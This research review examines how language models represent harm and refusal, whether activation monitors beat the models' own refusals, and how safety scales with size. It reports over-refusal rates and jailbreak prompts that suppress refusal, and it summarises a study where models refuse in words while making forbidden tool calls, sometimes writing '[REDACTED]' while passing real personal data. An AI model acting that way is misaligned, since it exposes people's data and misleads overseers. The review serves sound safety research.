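In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages, and found several that control refusal. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts controls refusal too. Some directions were independent, meaning that changing one didn't alter the effects of the others. Perpendicular directions aren't always independent in this sense, because later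 layers can mix them.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds, statements of inability and responses to incomplete requests. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in almost the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the reply, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

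Cancelling directions revealed a bigger difference. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. So inability and refusal seem to be partly separate inside these models, which is another reason for evaluators to count them separately. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that a chain of thought disrupts simple attempts to steer refusal in reasoning models.

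### Harm readings without refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues addressed the ambiguity by studying a model's mistakes, where it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so harm and refusal do not occur together. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the standard formatting that follows it, just before the reply begins.

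At the end of the request, the model's internal state for accepted harmful requests resembled its state for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, it resembled the state for requests that the model was about to answer. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the state at the first point mainly encodes harmfulness and the state at the second mainly encodes refusal. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions. In the two-number example, if the first number tracked harm and the second tracked refusal, a request at (6, 1) would register as harmful without triggering a refusal.

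To test whether these directions affect a model's judgement of harm, researchers asked models whether a request could do harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, models normally answered "Certainly", but either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The harm direction could therefore move the answer either way, while adding the refusal direction pushed it towards "No" regardless of the request.

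A reader of the researchers' online post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that a model that says "No" is answering the question rather than refusing. The researchers replied that the "refusal direction" is named for what it does, and that it may simply bring out words that usually begin a refusal. This would fit the evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

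Some prompts designed to get past refusal lowered the refusal reading but left the harm reading high. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can register harm and comply anyway. Karne, however, found that softer wording lowered the harm reading too. These findings can both be true because which reading drops depends on the prompt. *HARC* compared three kinds of manipulation and found that one mainly suppressed the refusal reading, another the harm reading, and the third both.

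Refusal can also weaken when a harmful request is not disguised. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that neutral extra instructions could make models of various types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the extra instructions seemed to shift how the model represented refusal. When they were present, adding a refusal direction computed without them did not restore refusal, but adding directions related to instructions and not to refusal did.

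This looks like a case of competing objectives. A direction that controls refusal in one context may not control it in another, which limits what a single measurement can establish. The internal analysis covers only one model, so other models may respond for different reasons.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If harm can register without triggering a refusal, a natural remedy is to tie the two signals together. *HARC* does this with extra training. It measures the harm reading, *p*<sub>harm</sub>, at the end of the request and the refusal reading, *p*<sub>ref</sub>, just before the reply, both as cosine similarities. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

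$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where *m* is the level that both readings should reach. If *m* were 0.3, a request with a harm reading of 0.4 and a refusal reading of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.2, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, any positive reading incurs a penalty. The formula never compares the two readings directly. It ties them together only by pushing both up on harmful requests and both down on harmless ones.

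The same kind of penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. The researchers added it because the harm reading often rose once a model had started writing a harmful answer, even when the request had not registered as harmful. For two of the three kinds of manipulation, the refusal reading also rose strongly, but the model kept writing.

The researchers tested four kinds of manipulation, two sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and five tests of ordinary ability. They compared *HARC* with plain fine-tuning on the same examples:

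| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, first set | Over-refusal, second set | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *HARC* | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0 |
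| Qwen2.5-7B | *HARC* | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |

*HARC* cut harmful compliance by nearly four fifths in both models, with little or no loss of ability or increase in over-refusal. Another method, RepBend, reduced Llama's harmful compliance further, to 7.8%, but the model then refused 88% of the first set of harmless requests.

Unlike the plain fine-tuning it is compared with, *HARC* also penalises the model for changing how it answers harmless requests. This could account for much of the difference in over-refusal and ability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linking harm and refusal.

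*HARC* helped least with the kind of manipulation that produced only weak harm and refusal signals. Compliance with those requests fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. The researchers explain that their method amplifies an existing harm signal and cannot easily create a missing one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compliance with the same kind of request fell from 69% to 24%, perhaps because the larger model registered more of the harm. The larger model's compliance with the other three kinds fell below 1%. The researchers did not test the defence against people who know about it and adapt to it, and someone who can retrain the model can undo it.

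### Whether the harm signal makes a better monitor

If models represent a request as harmful even when they answer it, a monitor that reads this representation should catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless examples. It identified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2 as harmful, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%.

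Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this idea on harder cases, using 15 open-weight models and 38 detectors that read activations. The 2,248 test requests were harmful ones reworded to look harmless or justified, and harmless ones reworded to look suspicious. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

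A detector can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so the researchers allowed each detector only as many false alarms as the model it monitored. If a model refused 24 harmless requests, its detector could flag 24 too. With this limit, Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful requests when it read activations at the end of the request, fewer than the model refused, and 44% when it read them just before the reply.

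The better result came from the point where Zhao and colleagues had located refusal, so the detector may mostly have been detecting whether the model was about to refuse. To test this, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. If a reading depends only on the request, it is the same for both models. In that case, if the requests model A refuses get the higher reading in 70% of comparisons, the requests model B refuses get it in the other 30%, and the two figures add up to 100%. If each reading instead follows its own model's decision, both figures can exceed 50%, making their sum more than 100%.

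The excess was 5 percentage points at the end of the request and 42 points just before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal gave an excess of 49 points. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that the earlier reading mostly reflects the request and the later one mostly reflects the model's decision. But no detector that was largely independent of the model's decision clearly beat the model's own refusals on the full test.

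Even the later reading's advantage is partly an artefact of how the researchers identified refusals. They searched for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals without a stock phrase. A detector that flagged those replies was often picking up reluctance the model had already shown.

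The earlier reading had a different weakness in that it contained little beyond the wording. A simple classifier based on word and word-pair frequencies ranked the requests by harmfulness better than Latent Guard did in all 15 models. The classifier was trained on 4,000 examples and the original Latent Guard on only 200, but giving Latent Guard the larger set hardly helped. More flexible detectors did better with that set, but they only matched classifiers that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text.

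These results can be reconciled with the high harm readings Zhao and colleagues reported. When Mishra and colleagues set the alarm threshold using ordinary harmless requests, one detector flagged 72% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that models had answered, but also 35% of the harmless requests reworded to look suspicious. A high harm reading on an answered request is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because many harmless requests produce one too.

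The original evidence may also have included mislabelled replies. Zhao and colleagues used incomplete prompt formatting to collect some of the harmful requests they counted as accepted. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with Llama-3-8B, the model complied with only 10% of the 226 requests it had supposedly accepted. It had mostly become less coherent.

The harm reading seemed to contain something that refusal missed for one group of requests, harmful ones that came with a persuasive justification. Models refused only about 5% of these, while detectors reading the end of the request caught up to 26%. Models refused 65% of harmful requests in which only the surface wording had been changed, and most of these detectors caught fewer.

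Better detectors may find more than Mishra and colleagues did. Theirs were fairly simple and were tested at two points in the text, so they could have missed a judgement spread over many tokens, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that its detector, which also uses internal activity, generalised to new benchmarks better than guard models did. This is encouraging for monitoring, but outperforming guard models doesn't show that a detector outperforms the monitored model's own refusals at the same rate of false alarms.

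### Why a model may not use a signal that researchers can read

The two-number example shows how a readable signal can mislead. Suppose the model refuses only when the second number is above 3.5, whatever the first number is. The direction (0.8, 0.6) still separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones perfectly, and adding (4, 3) still makes the model refuse both harmless requests. But the model answers the request at (6, 1), even though its reading along that direction is on the harmful side.

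The high reading comes almost entirely from the first number, which plays no part in refusal, so it does not show that the model recognized the request as harmful and complied anyway. That number might track a topic or alarming words that were common in the harmful examples. Activations preserve a lot of information about the text, and a detector can learn to extract information that the model never uses. For example, the activations of Ana's assistant surely reflect that the calendar is Ben's, since his name is in the request, but detecting this would not show that the assistant took his ownership into account before deleting anything.

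A high reading on the harm direction is not enough to show that a model recognizes a request as harmful and complies anyway. The cake experiment is stronger evidence that the model uses this direction to judge harm, because changing the model's activations along it changed the model's answer when asked whether a request was harmful. The experiment does not show that the model makes this judgment without being asked, or that the judgment affects refusal.

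*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested more directly which information refusal uses. The study swapped activations between matched pairs of requests and measured how far the model's signals for moral judgement and refusal moved. It then repeated the swap with only the part of the activations that represents moral content. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this partial swap reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. The moral content was evidently available, since it affected the model's judgement, but refusal used only a narrow part of it, mainly a signal of harm.

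The test used only 42 pairs, and the difference between judgement and refusal in the study's direct comparison could be due to chance. Results also differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar swap reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in that model seems to use moral content broadly. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

Olmo 3's published training stages also show when moral understanding and refusal appeared. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated it without rebuilding it. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model, so post-training created most of it. In this model at least, the refusal mechanism seems to draw on only part of the moral understanding that was already in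 place before safety training.

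## Whether the gap widens with model size and from one generation to the next

The gap can widen from smaller to larger models in one family, or from one generation of a developer's models to the next. If the developer trained all the sizes in roughly the same way, the differences between them are mainly due to scale. A new generation may differ from the last in size, data and safety training all at once, so an improvement could come from any of these.

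### Planning ability and danger avoidance

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) directly compared two growth rates. They built DESPITE, a set of 12,279 tasks in which a language model plans a robot's actions. In their main example, a person tells the robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot follows the instruction if it puts the knife on the table, but the child can reach it there. To follow the instruction safely, the robot can put the knife in a drawer and close the drawer.

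Each task describes a scene in a formal language. The model sees the facts of the scene (including that a child is near the table), the goal, and the available actions with the conditions for using them. Nobody tells it that leaving a knife near a child is dangerous. A checking program does have that rule. It runs the plan step by step and counts the dangers, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement. The researchers report three main rates:

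- *Feasibility* is the share of plans that achieve the goal, safely or not.
- *Safety* is the share that achieve the goal without triggering any danger.
- *Safety intention* is the share that trigger no danger, whether or not they would work. If an action would be impossible, the program changes the scene to make it possible and carries on.

One study tested 23 models on 1,044 of its harder tasks, measuring planning by a feasibility rate and danger avoidance by a safety intention rate. For the 18 open-weight models, which had 3 to 671 billion parameters, it fitted a straight line to each rate against the logarithm of model size. Feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and safety intention by 4.5 points. Danger avoidance therefore improved about a sixth as fast as planning (ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.34). If this trend held, an open-weight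 model would need around 200,000 trillion parameters to avoid danger as often as the best proprietary model.

| Model | Plan worked | Plan avoided danger, working or not | Worked and was safe | Worked but was dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.9% | 45.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 21.7% | 55.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
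| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning, 671 billion | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

Across all 23 models, the safety rate (*S*) was close to the product of feasibility (*F*) and safety intention (*SI*):

$$S \approx F \times SI$$

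A model whose plans work half the time and avoid danger half the time will therefore complete about a quarter of its tasks safely. Danger avoidance hardly changed with size, so larger open models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. More of their dangerous plans worked too, and the share of tasks with a working but dangerous plan rose from 0.5% in the smallest Llama model to 30.9% in the largest. With planning in place of understanding, the formula *R* = *U*(1 − *G*) predicts the same pattern when an ability starts near zero and grows by a larger factor than failures shrink.

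Three proprietary reasoning models did considerably better. GPT-5 avoided danger in 81% of its plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 74% and Gemini 3 Pro in 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which ran without reasoning, scored 50% and 55%, and no open model with reasoning scored above 57%. So neither proprietary training nor reasoning was enough by itself, and three models are too few to show that the combination is what matters. The companies' published accounts of their training don't explain the difference either, as OpenAI describes the same safe-completion method for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

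### What a failed plan scores

The nearly flat trend depends heavily on the weakest planners, whose scores are hard to interpret. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced a working plan for about five of the 1,044 tasks, yet it got credit for avoiding danger in 41% of the tasks. The checking program skips any action that the task doesn't define, so an empty plan, or one made up entirely of undefined actions, can't trigger a danger and counts as avoiding it. A plan in which the robot moves around but never picks up the knife also counts. If small models get more of this default credit than large ones, real danger avoidance improves faster with size than the 4.5-point difference suggests.

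Zhang and colleagues checked the measure. People who inspected 50 plans agreed with the program's result every time on whether the model had tried to avoid the danger. That is reassuring, but the plans were spread over many models, so few came from any one weak planner. In another check, the program classified every plan that worked correctly, but this doesn't show how accurate it is on plans that failed.

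Looking only at plans that worked removes the default credit. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 14% of working plans were safe, although 38% of all its plans counted as avoiding danger. With 72 billion parameters, the figures were 39% and 51%. In a straight-line fit to the published figures for all 18 open models, the safe share of working plans rises by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, or by about 10 if the two models that produced five or fewer working plans are excluded.

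This alternative probably errs in the other direction, because the safe share of working plans can rise with planning ability alone. The safe plan typically needs one more action than the dangerous one, so a weak planner has one more chance to get it wrong. Suppose a model attempts the safe plan half the time and gets each action right 60% of the time. A dangerous plan of four actions will work 13% of the time and a safe plan of five actions 8%, so only 37.5% of its working plans will be safe. A model that attempted the safe plan equally often but got 99% of actions right would score almost 50%. Real danger avoidance therefore probably improved by between 4.5 and 12 points, well below the 26.8 points for planning.

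The same problem affects the product formula. If all of a model's plans work, its safety rate equals its safety intention by definition, so the formula has to hold. The formula is less accurate for models whose plans fail more often. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning, it predicts that 9% of plans will work safely, but the actual figure was 3.3%.

DESPITE also differs from a test of refusal, because every instruction to the robot is benign and refusing to put down the knife, for example, would not help. A model has to foresee a danger and find another way to do the job, so the test mainly measures harm recognition. A model could do badly on such tasks and still refuse every openly harmful request.

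Differences between tasks support the idea that planning and danger avoidance are separate abilities. Longer plans made tasks much harder to complete but only slightly more dangerous, while extra steps for safety raised the danger more than the difficulty. Models also struggled with dangers that no sensor could detect, such as interrupting a church service to make a delivery. GPT-5 completed 87% of tasks safely when the danger was physical and 64% when it involved privacy or social norms. With irrelevant actions added to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini's planning stayed almost perfect, but its danger avoidance fell by 24 points.

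### Refusal in models of different sizes

*SSP-Bench* tests refusal itself. A language model wrote its 1,768 harmful prompts, many of them based on documented incidents involving AI, so the tested models are unlikely to have seen them in training. An automated judge labelled each reply safe or unsafe. A separate set contains harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Three families show how both kinds of error changed with size:

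| Family | Parameters (billions) | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss | 20 | 2.9% | 21.8% |
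| gpt-oss | 120 | 0.6% | 12.7% |

Refusal evidently doesn't change in a consistent direction as models get larger. Only Gemma 3 became less safe with size. Qwen3.5 stayed about equally safe over a thirtyfold increase in size while refusing somewhat fewer harmless questions, and the larger gpt-oss model was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless questions. In Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model was safer than the 70-billion one, but the two smallest models didn't continue the trend.

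The floor effect may also explain part of the Gemma 3 trend. In one published pair of replies, the smallest model's reply counts as safe because its advice was too general to do harm. That model also got more than half of a set of factual questions wrong, while the largest got about 14% wrong. The largest model's tendency to warn and then comply is better evidence of a weak gate.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the Gemma 3 figures. First, the percentages for each kind of harm only make sense if the Gemma 3 models received a different number of prompts from the other models (for example, 118 on cyber threats instead of 151). Comparisons within the family are probably sound, but comparisons with other models are less so. Second, the largest Gemma 3 model is 85.5% safe in the main results but 13.5% safe in a table comparing two automated judges. *SSP-Bench* doesn't explain the discrepancy.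 The judge comparison omits the smaller Gemma 3 models, so we can't tell whether the trend holds in its figures.

### A different sense of "bigger is safer"

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, seem to contradict the Gemma 3 result, but they measured something else. They studied how well a model copes with misleading examples when it learns a task from examples in its prompt. For a simplified one-layer model, they prove an upper limit on the error when an adversary shifts the tasks away from what the model expects:

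$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{normal error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{small terms}$$

*ρ* is the size of the shift, *d* the number of values that describe each example, and *N* the number of examples. The model's capacity is *m*, the width of its attention heads, which relate different parts of the text to each other. *C*₁ and *C*₂ don't depend on *ρ*, *m* or *N*. The first penalty halves when *m* quadruples, so the shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of *m*. The second penalty doesn't depend on *m*, so for a fixed number of examples the guarantee eventually stops improving as *m* grows.

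The researchers also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to label text as safe or unsafe after reading a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. With eight examples, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed above 70% accuracy until about 44% of the labels were wrong. That threshold rose to about 51% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 59% for the 3-billion one. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one.

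None of this involves refusal. Once they could do the task, the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 tolerated nearly the same share of wrong labels, so post-training, where most refusal training happens, made little difference. A model that stays accurate when most labels are wrong is presumably relying on what it learned in training about safe and unsafe text. If so, the result supports the claim that understanding improves with size more than the claim that gating does.

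### How the cost of correction grows

Size could make a model less safe before correction and still make it easier to correct. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore measures the work needed to reach a fixed level of safety. The "alignment burden" of a risk is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or computation, that a given method needs to bring a model to a set target. Canale models it as a power law:

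$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

*N* is the size of the model, *a* is a constant, and the exponent *α* shows how fast the burden grows. Each risk *r* has its own values. If the budget grows in proportion to *N*, the share of it that safety uses up is proportional to

$$\frac{B_r(N)}{N} = a_r N^{\alpha_r - 1}$$

The threshold is 1 because the budget grows in proportion to model size. With an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times larger needs four times as much corrective work, so the share of the budget spent on it falls by 60%. With an exponent of 1.2, the model needs almost 16 times as much, and the share rises by 58%. Canale calls the second situation alignment debt.

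Whether safety work becomes a growing burden as models get larger depends on the budget it is compared with. If a developer increases training text in proportion to model size *N*, training computation grows with *N*², and safety work grows relative to that computation only if its exponent is above 2. A better safety method could also lower the exponent.

Canale first reanalysed public data on Pythia models that other researchers had trained to classify text, for example to spot spam. These researchers had attacked each classifier with text designed to fool it and then trained it on the attacks. The computation needed to cut the success rate of attacks on the spam classifiers to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. This computation was about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model and about 0.03% for the largest. But smaller models went through more rounds of training, up to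 60 compared with 5 for the largest, which may have inflated the computation recorded for them and made the exponent look too low.

Canale then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same method for every size. The intervals below are the wide ones that decide each verdict, and a risk counts as getting relatively cheaper only if its whole interval is below 0.9:

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
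|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively cheaper with size |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper with size |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper with size |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

How often a problem such as sycophancy occurs should be measured separately from how much training it takes to fix. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But in two of three runs, the largest model needed only 128 to 256 training examples to reach the target, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

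The favourable verdicts are weaker for large models. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences. Estimates of the slope at 72 billion parameters were close to 1 for both, with wide intervals. Larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When the target was to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined.

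Canale's mathematics predicts a rising slope if a burden is the sum of several power laws. Suppose one part is 100*n*<sup>0.5</sup> and another is *n*<sup>1.2</sup>, where *n* is size relative to the smallest model. Between *n* = 1 and *n* = 10, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.52, because the first part is much bigger. At very large sizes, the second part, which measurements of only small models would miss, dominates and the exponent approaches 1.2.

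Canale also trained five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to show a hidden behaviour in response to a particular trigger. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived as many as 4,096 examples in four of the five models. This was a single artificial flaw, but the result suggests that a small number of examples can correct only the failures that developers know about.

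The growth-gap argument depends on how often language models refuse harmful requests, which none of these experiments measured. Earlier findings in Canale's survey are mixed. In one study, models with refusal training became harder to manipulate as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while another found no relation between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion. Canale does not say which result applies to current frontier models.

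### From one generation to the next

*SSP-Bench* also includes successive models from several developers:

| Models, older to newer | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 32.0% → 3.1% | 3.9% → 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 → Claude 4.5 | 0.7% → 6.8% | 32.2% → 3.2% |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 → Grok 4.1 | 28.0% → 31.5% → 31.2% | 1.6% → 0.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 14.5% → 20.0% | 0.3% → 2.0% |

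OpenAI's newer model gave a tenth as many unsafe replies as GPT-4o but refused somewhat more harmless questions. GPT-4o could presumably understand nearly all the harmful prompts already, so almost all of this change must come from better gating. Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction. Claude 3.5 hardly ever gave an unsafe reply but refused almost a third of the harmless questions, while Claude 4.5 refused far fewer of them but gave slightly more unsafe replies. Each older model made one of the two errors about 32% of the time, and neither newer model made either error more than 8% of the time.

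For these two companies, the gap on this test narrowed, and greater size is unlikely to be the cause. A comparison with another leaderboard lists the newer models as GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku and the older Claude as 3.5 Sonnet. If these are the models in the table, both newer ones come from their companies' smaller, cheaper ranges. Both changes went in the same direction under a second, more lenient judge, which rated 7.4% of replies unsafe for GPT-4o and 0.8% for GPT-5, and 0% and 0.6% for the two Claude models.

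Other developers made no such progress, so a capable new model isn't automatically better at deciding what to refuse. Grok's rate of unsafe replies stayed around 30%. Google's Gemini 3 answered every harmless question but gave unsafe replies to 44.5% of the harmful prompts. Gemma 4 looks slightly worse than Gemma 3 on both measures, although the two may have received different prompts.

Differences between developers suggest that training choices matter too. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave unsafe replies to 1.4% of harmful prompts, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did so for 48.3%. Part of that difference arises because the Qwen model refuses more often in general. It refused 21% of harmless questions, compared with about 1% for the Llama model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, which audited 21 models, likewise concludes that post-training data and safety methods affect both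 unsafe replies and refusals of harmless questions, independently of a model's architecture.

OpenAI's progress would not have shown up on a leaderboard that averages nine older public safety tests, where GPT-4o scored 97.3% and GPT-5 scored 95.6%. Seven of those tests check whether a model refuses, and the other two check its replies for offensive content. Model rankings on the new prompts had almost no correlation with rankings on the nine-test average (−0.02), but had a correlation of 0.67 with rankings on the seven refusal tests alone.

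Counting only outright refusals can also give the wrong trend. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put 50 openly harmful requests to GPT-6-Luna three times each. The model gave harmful help in 2.7% of cases, explicitly refused in 46%, and did neither in about half. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages models to give limited help where older ones refused. If its newer models increasingly do this, their refusal rate could fall while their gating improves.

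In DESPITE, newer generations of models didn't avoid danger more reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided it in 74% of its plans and its successor in 72%. Three successive Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 50%, 56% and 45%. None of the models' developers documents any training aimed at safe robot planning, so they may not have tried to improve it.

Progress was also small when harmful requests looked like routine work. *SSP-Bench* includes 5,000 prompts that ask a model to process medical or legal documents in ways that would expose personal details. GPT-4o protected the details in 47% of cases and GPT-5 in 53%, while Claude went from 52% to 54%, the best result of any model. Some of the replies that exposed details may be acceptable, because someone who already has a document could have good reason to want help with it. But the results varied widely with the form of the request. GPT-5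 never exposed the details when the prompt looked like a database query, and did so 93% of the time when it looked like ordinary rewriting.

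## Refusing in words while acting through tools

According to the third premise, a model acts on the intent it has inferred unless something stops it. In a chat, a refusal is enough, because the model produces only the reply. An agent also makes tool calls, and a refusal in the text doesn't cancel them. If Ana's assistant writes that it cannot remove Ben's meetings but also calls the delete function, the call still deletes them.

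### Written refusals alongside forbidden calls

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this mismatch in six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each model acted as an assistant with four or five tools in a regulated field, such as finance or pharmaceuticals. It received requests it should have refused, such as one to pull confidential patient records. Some requests were plain and others were manipulative.

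The researchers repeated each request under three sets of standing instructions. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to use its tools. They collected 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 runs of legitimate requests as a control.

A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model attempts at least one forbidden tool call but its final text refuses and reveals none of the personal data planted in the tools. All six models produced such cases. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. The rate was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four. Under the cautious instructions, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

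GPT-5.2's written refusals were a poor guide to its actions. With the tool-encouraging instructions, it made a forbidden call in about 84% of all runs, or roughly 87% of the runs without a clean refusal. A forbidden call was only slightly less likely when the model refused in writing.

### What the scoring counts as forbidden

The 79% figure probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 contradicted itself. The mock data tools return everything they hold, whatever the query, and their descriptions carry a warning that the data is sensitive, so in four of the six fields any call to such a tool counts as forbidden. In the other two, the scoring also depends on what the model asked for. Still, the rules don't often flag ordinary tool use. Legitimate requests triggered them in only 3.8% of runs, though DeepSeek's rate was 14.2%.

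The timing of the two measurements is a bigger problem, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text only after the last tool call. A model could therefore query a database, see personal records in the result and decline to pass them on, and the run would count as a GAP case. GPT-5.2 was partly following the tool-encouraging instructions, which make this order likely by requiring the model to always call the relevant tools before responding.

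Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains most cases. Of the 219 GAP cases that remained under the cautious instructions, 167 involved a single forbidden call, which they consider hard to attribute to exploration. But a model that looked, saw sensitive data and stopped would also make one call and then refuse. Their better argument is that the call itself is the violation, because a real system would have returned the records before the model refused.

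GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" in its text while passing the real personal details to a tool. In 54% of its runs with the tool-encouraging instructions, however, it made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its reply. These runs are worse than GAP cases but don't count as such, since the text wasn't safe either. A model can therefore have a low GAP rate because it rarely refused.

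Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tools at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage lies mainly in avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, because a model that correctly turns down a forbidden request often has no reason to call any tool, and counting only runs with calls leaves out those successes.

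In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls before they took effect. This made no detectable difference to how often models attempted them. The largest change for any model was 4.5 percentage points, and the samples were too small to detect effects below 10 to 13 points. The test was also unlikely to find a deterrent effect, because nobody told the models about the block and each run started afresh. A model could learn of the block only by attempting a forbidden call, and a single attempt already counted as a failure.

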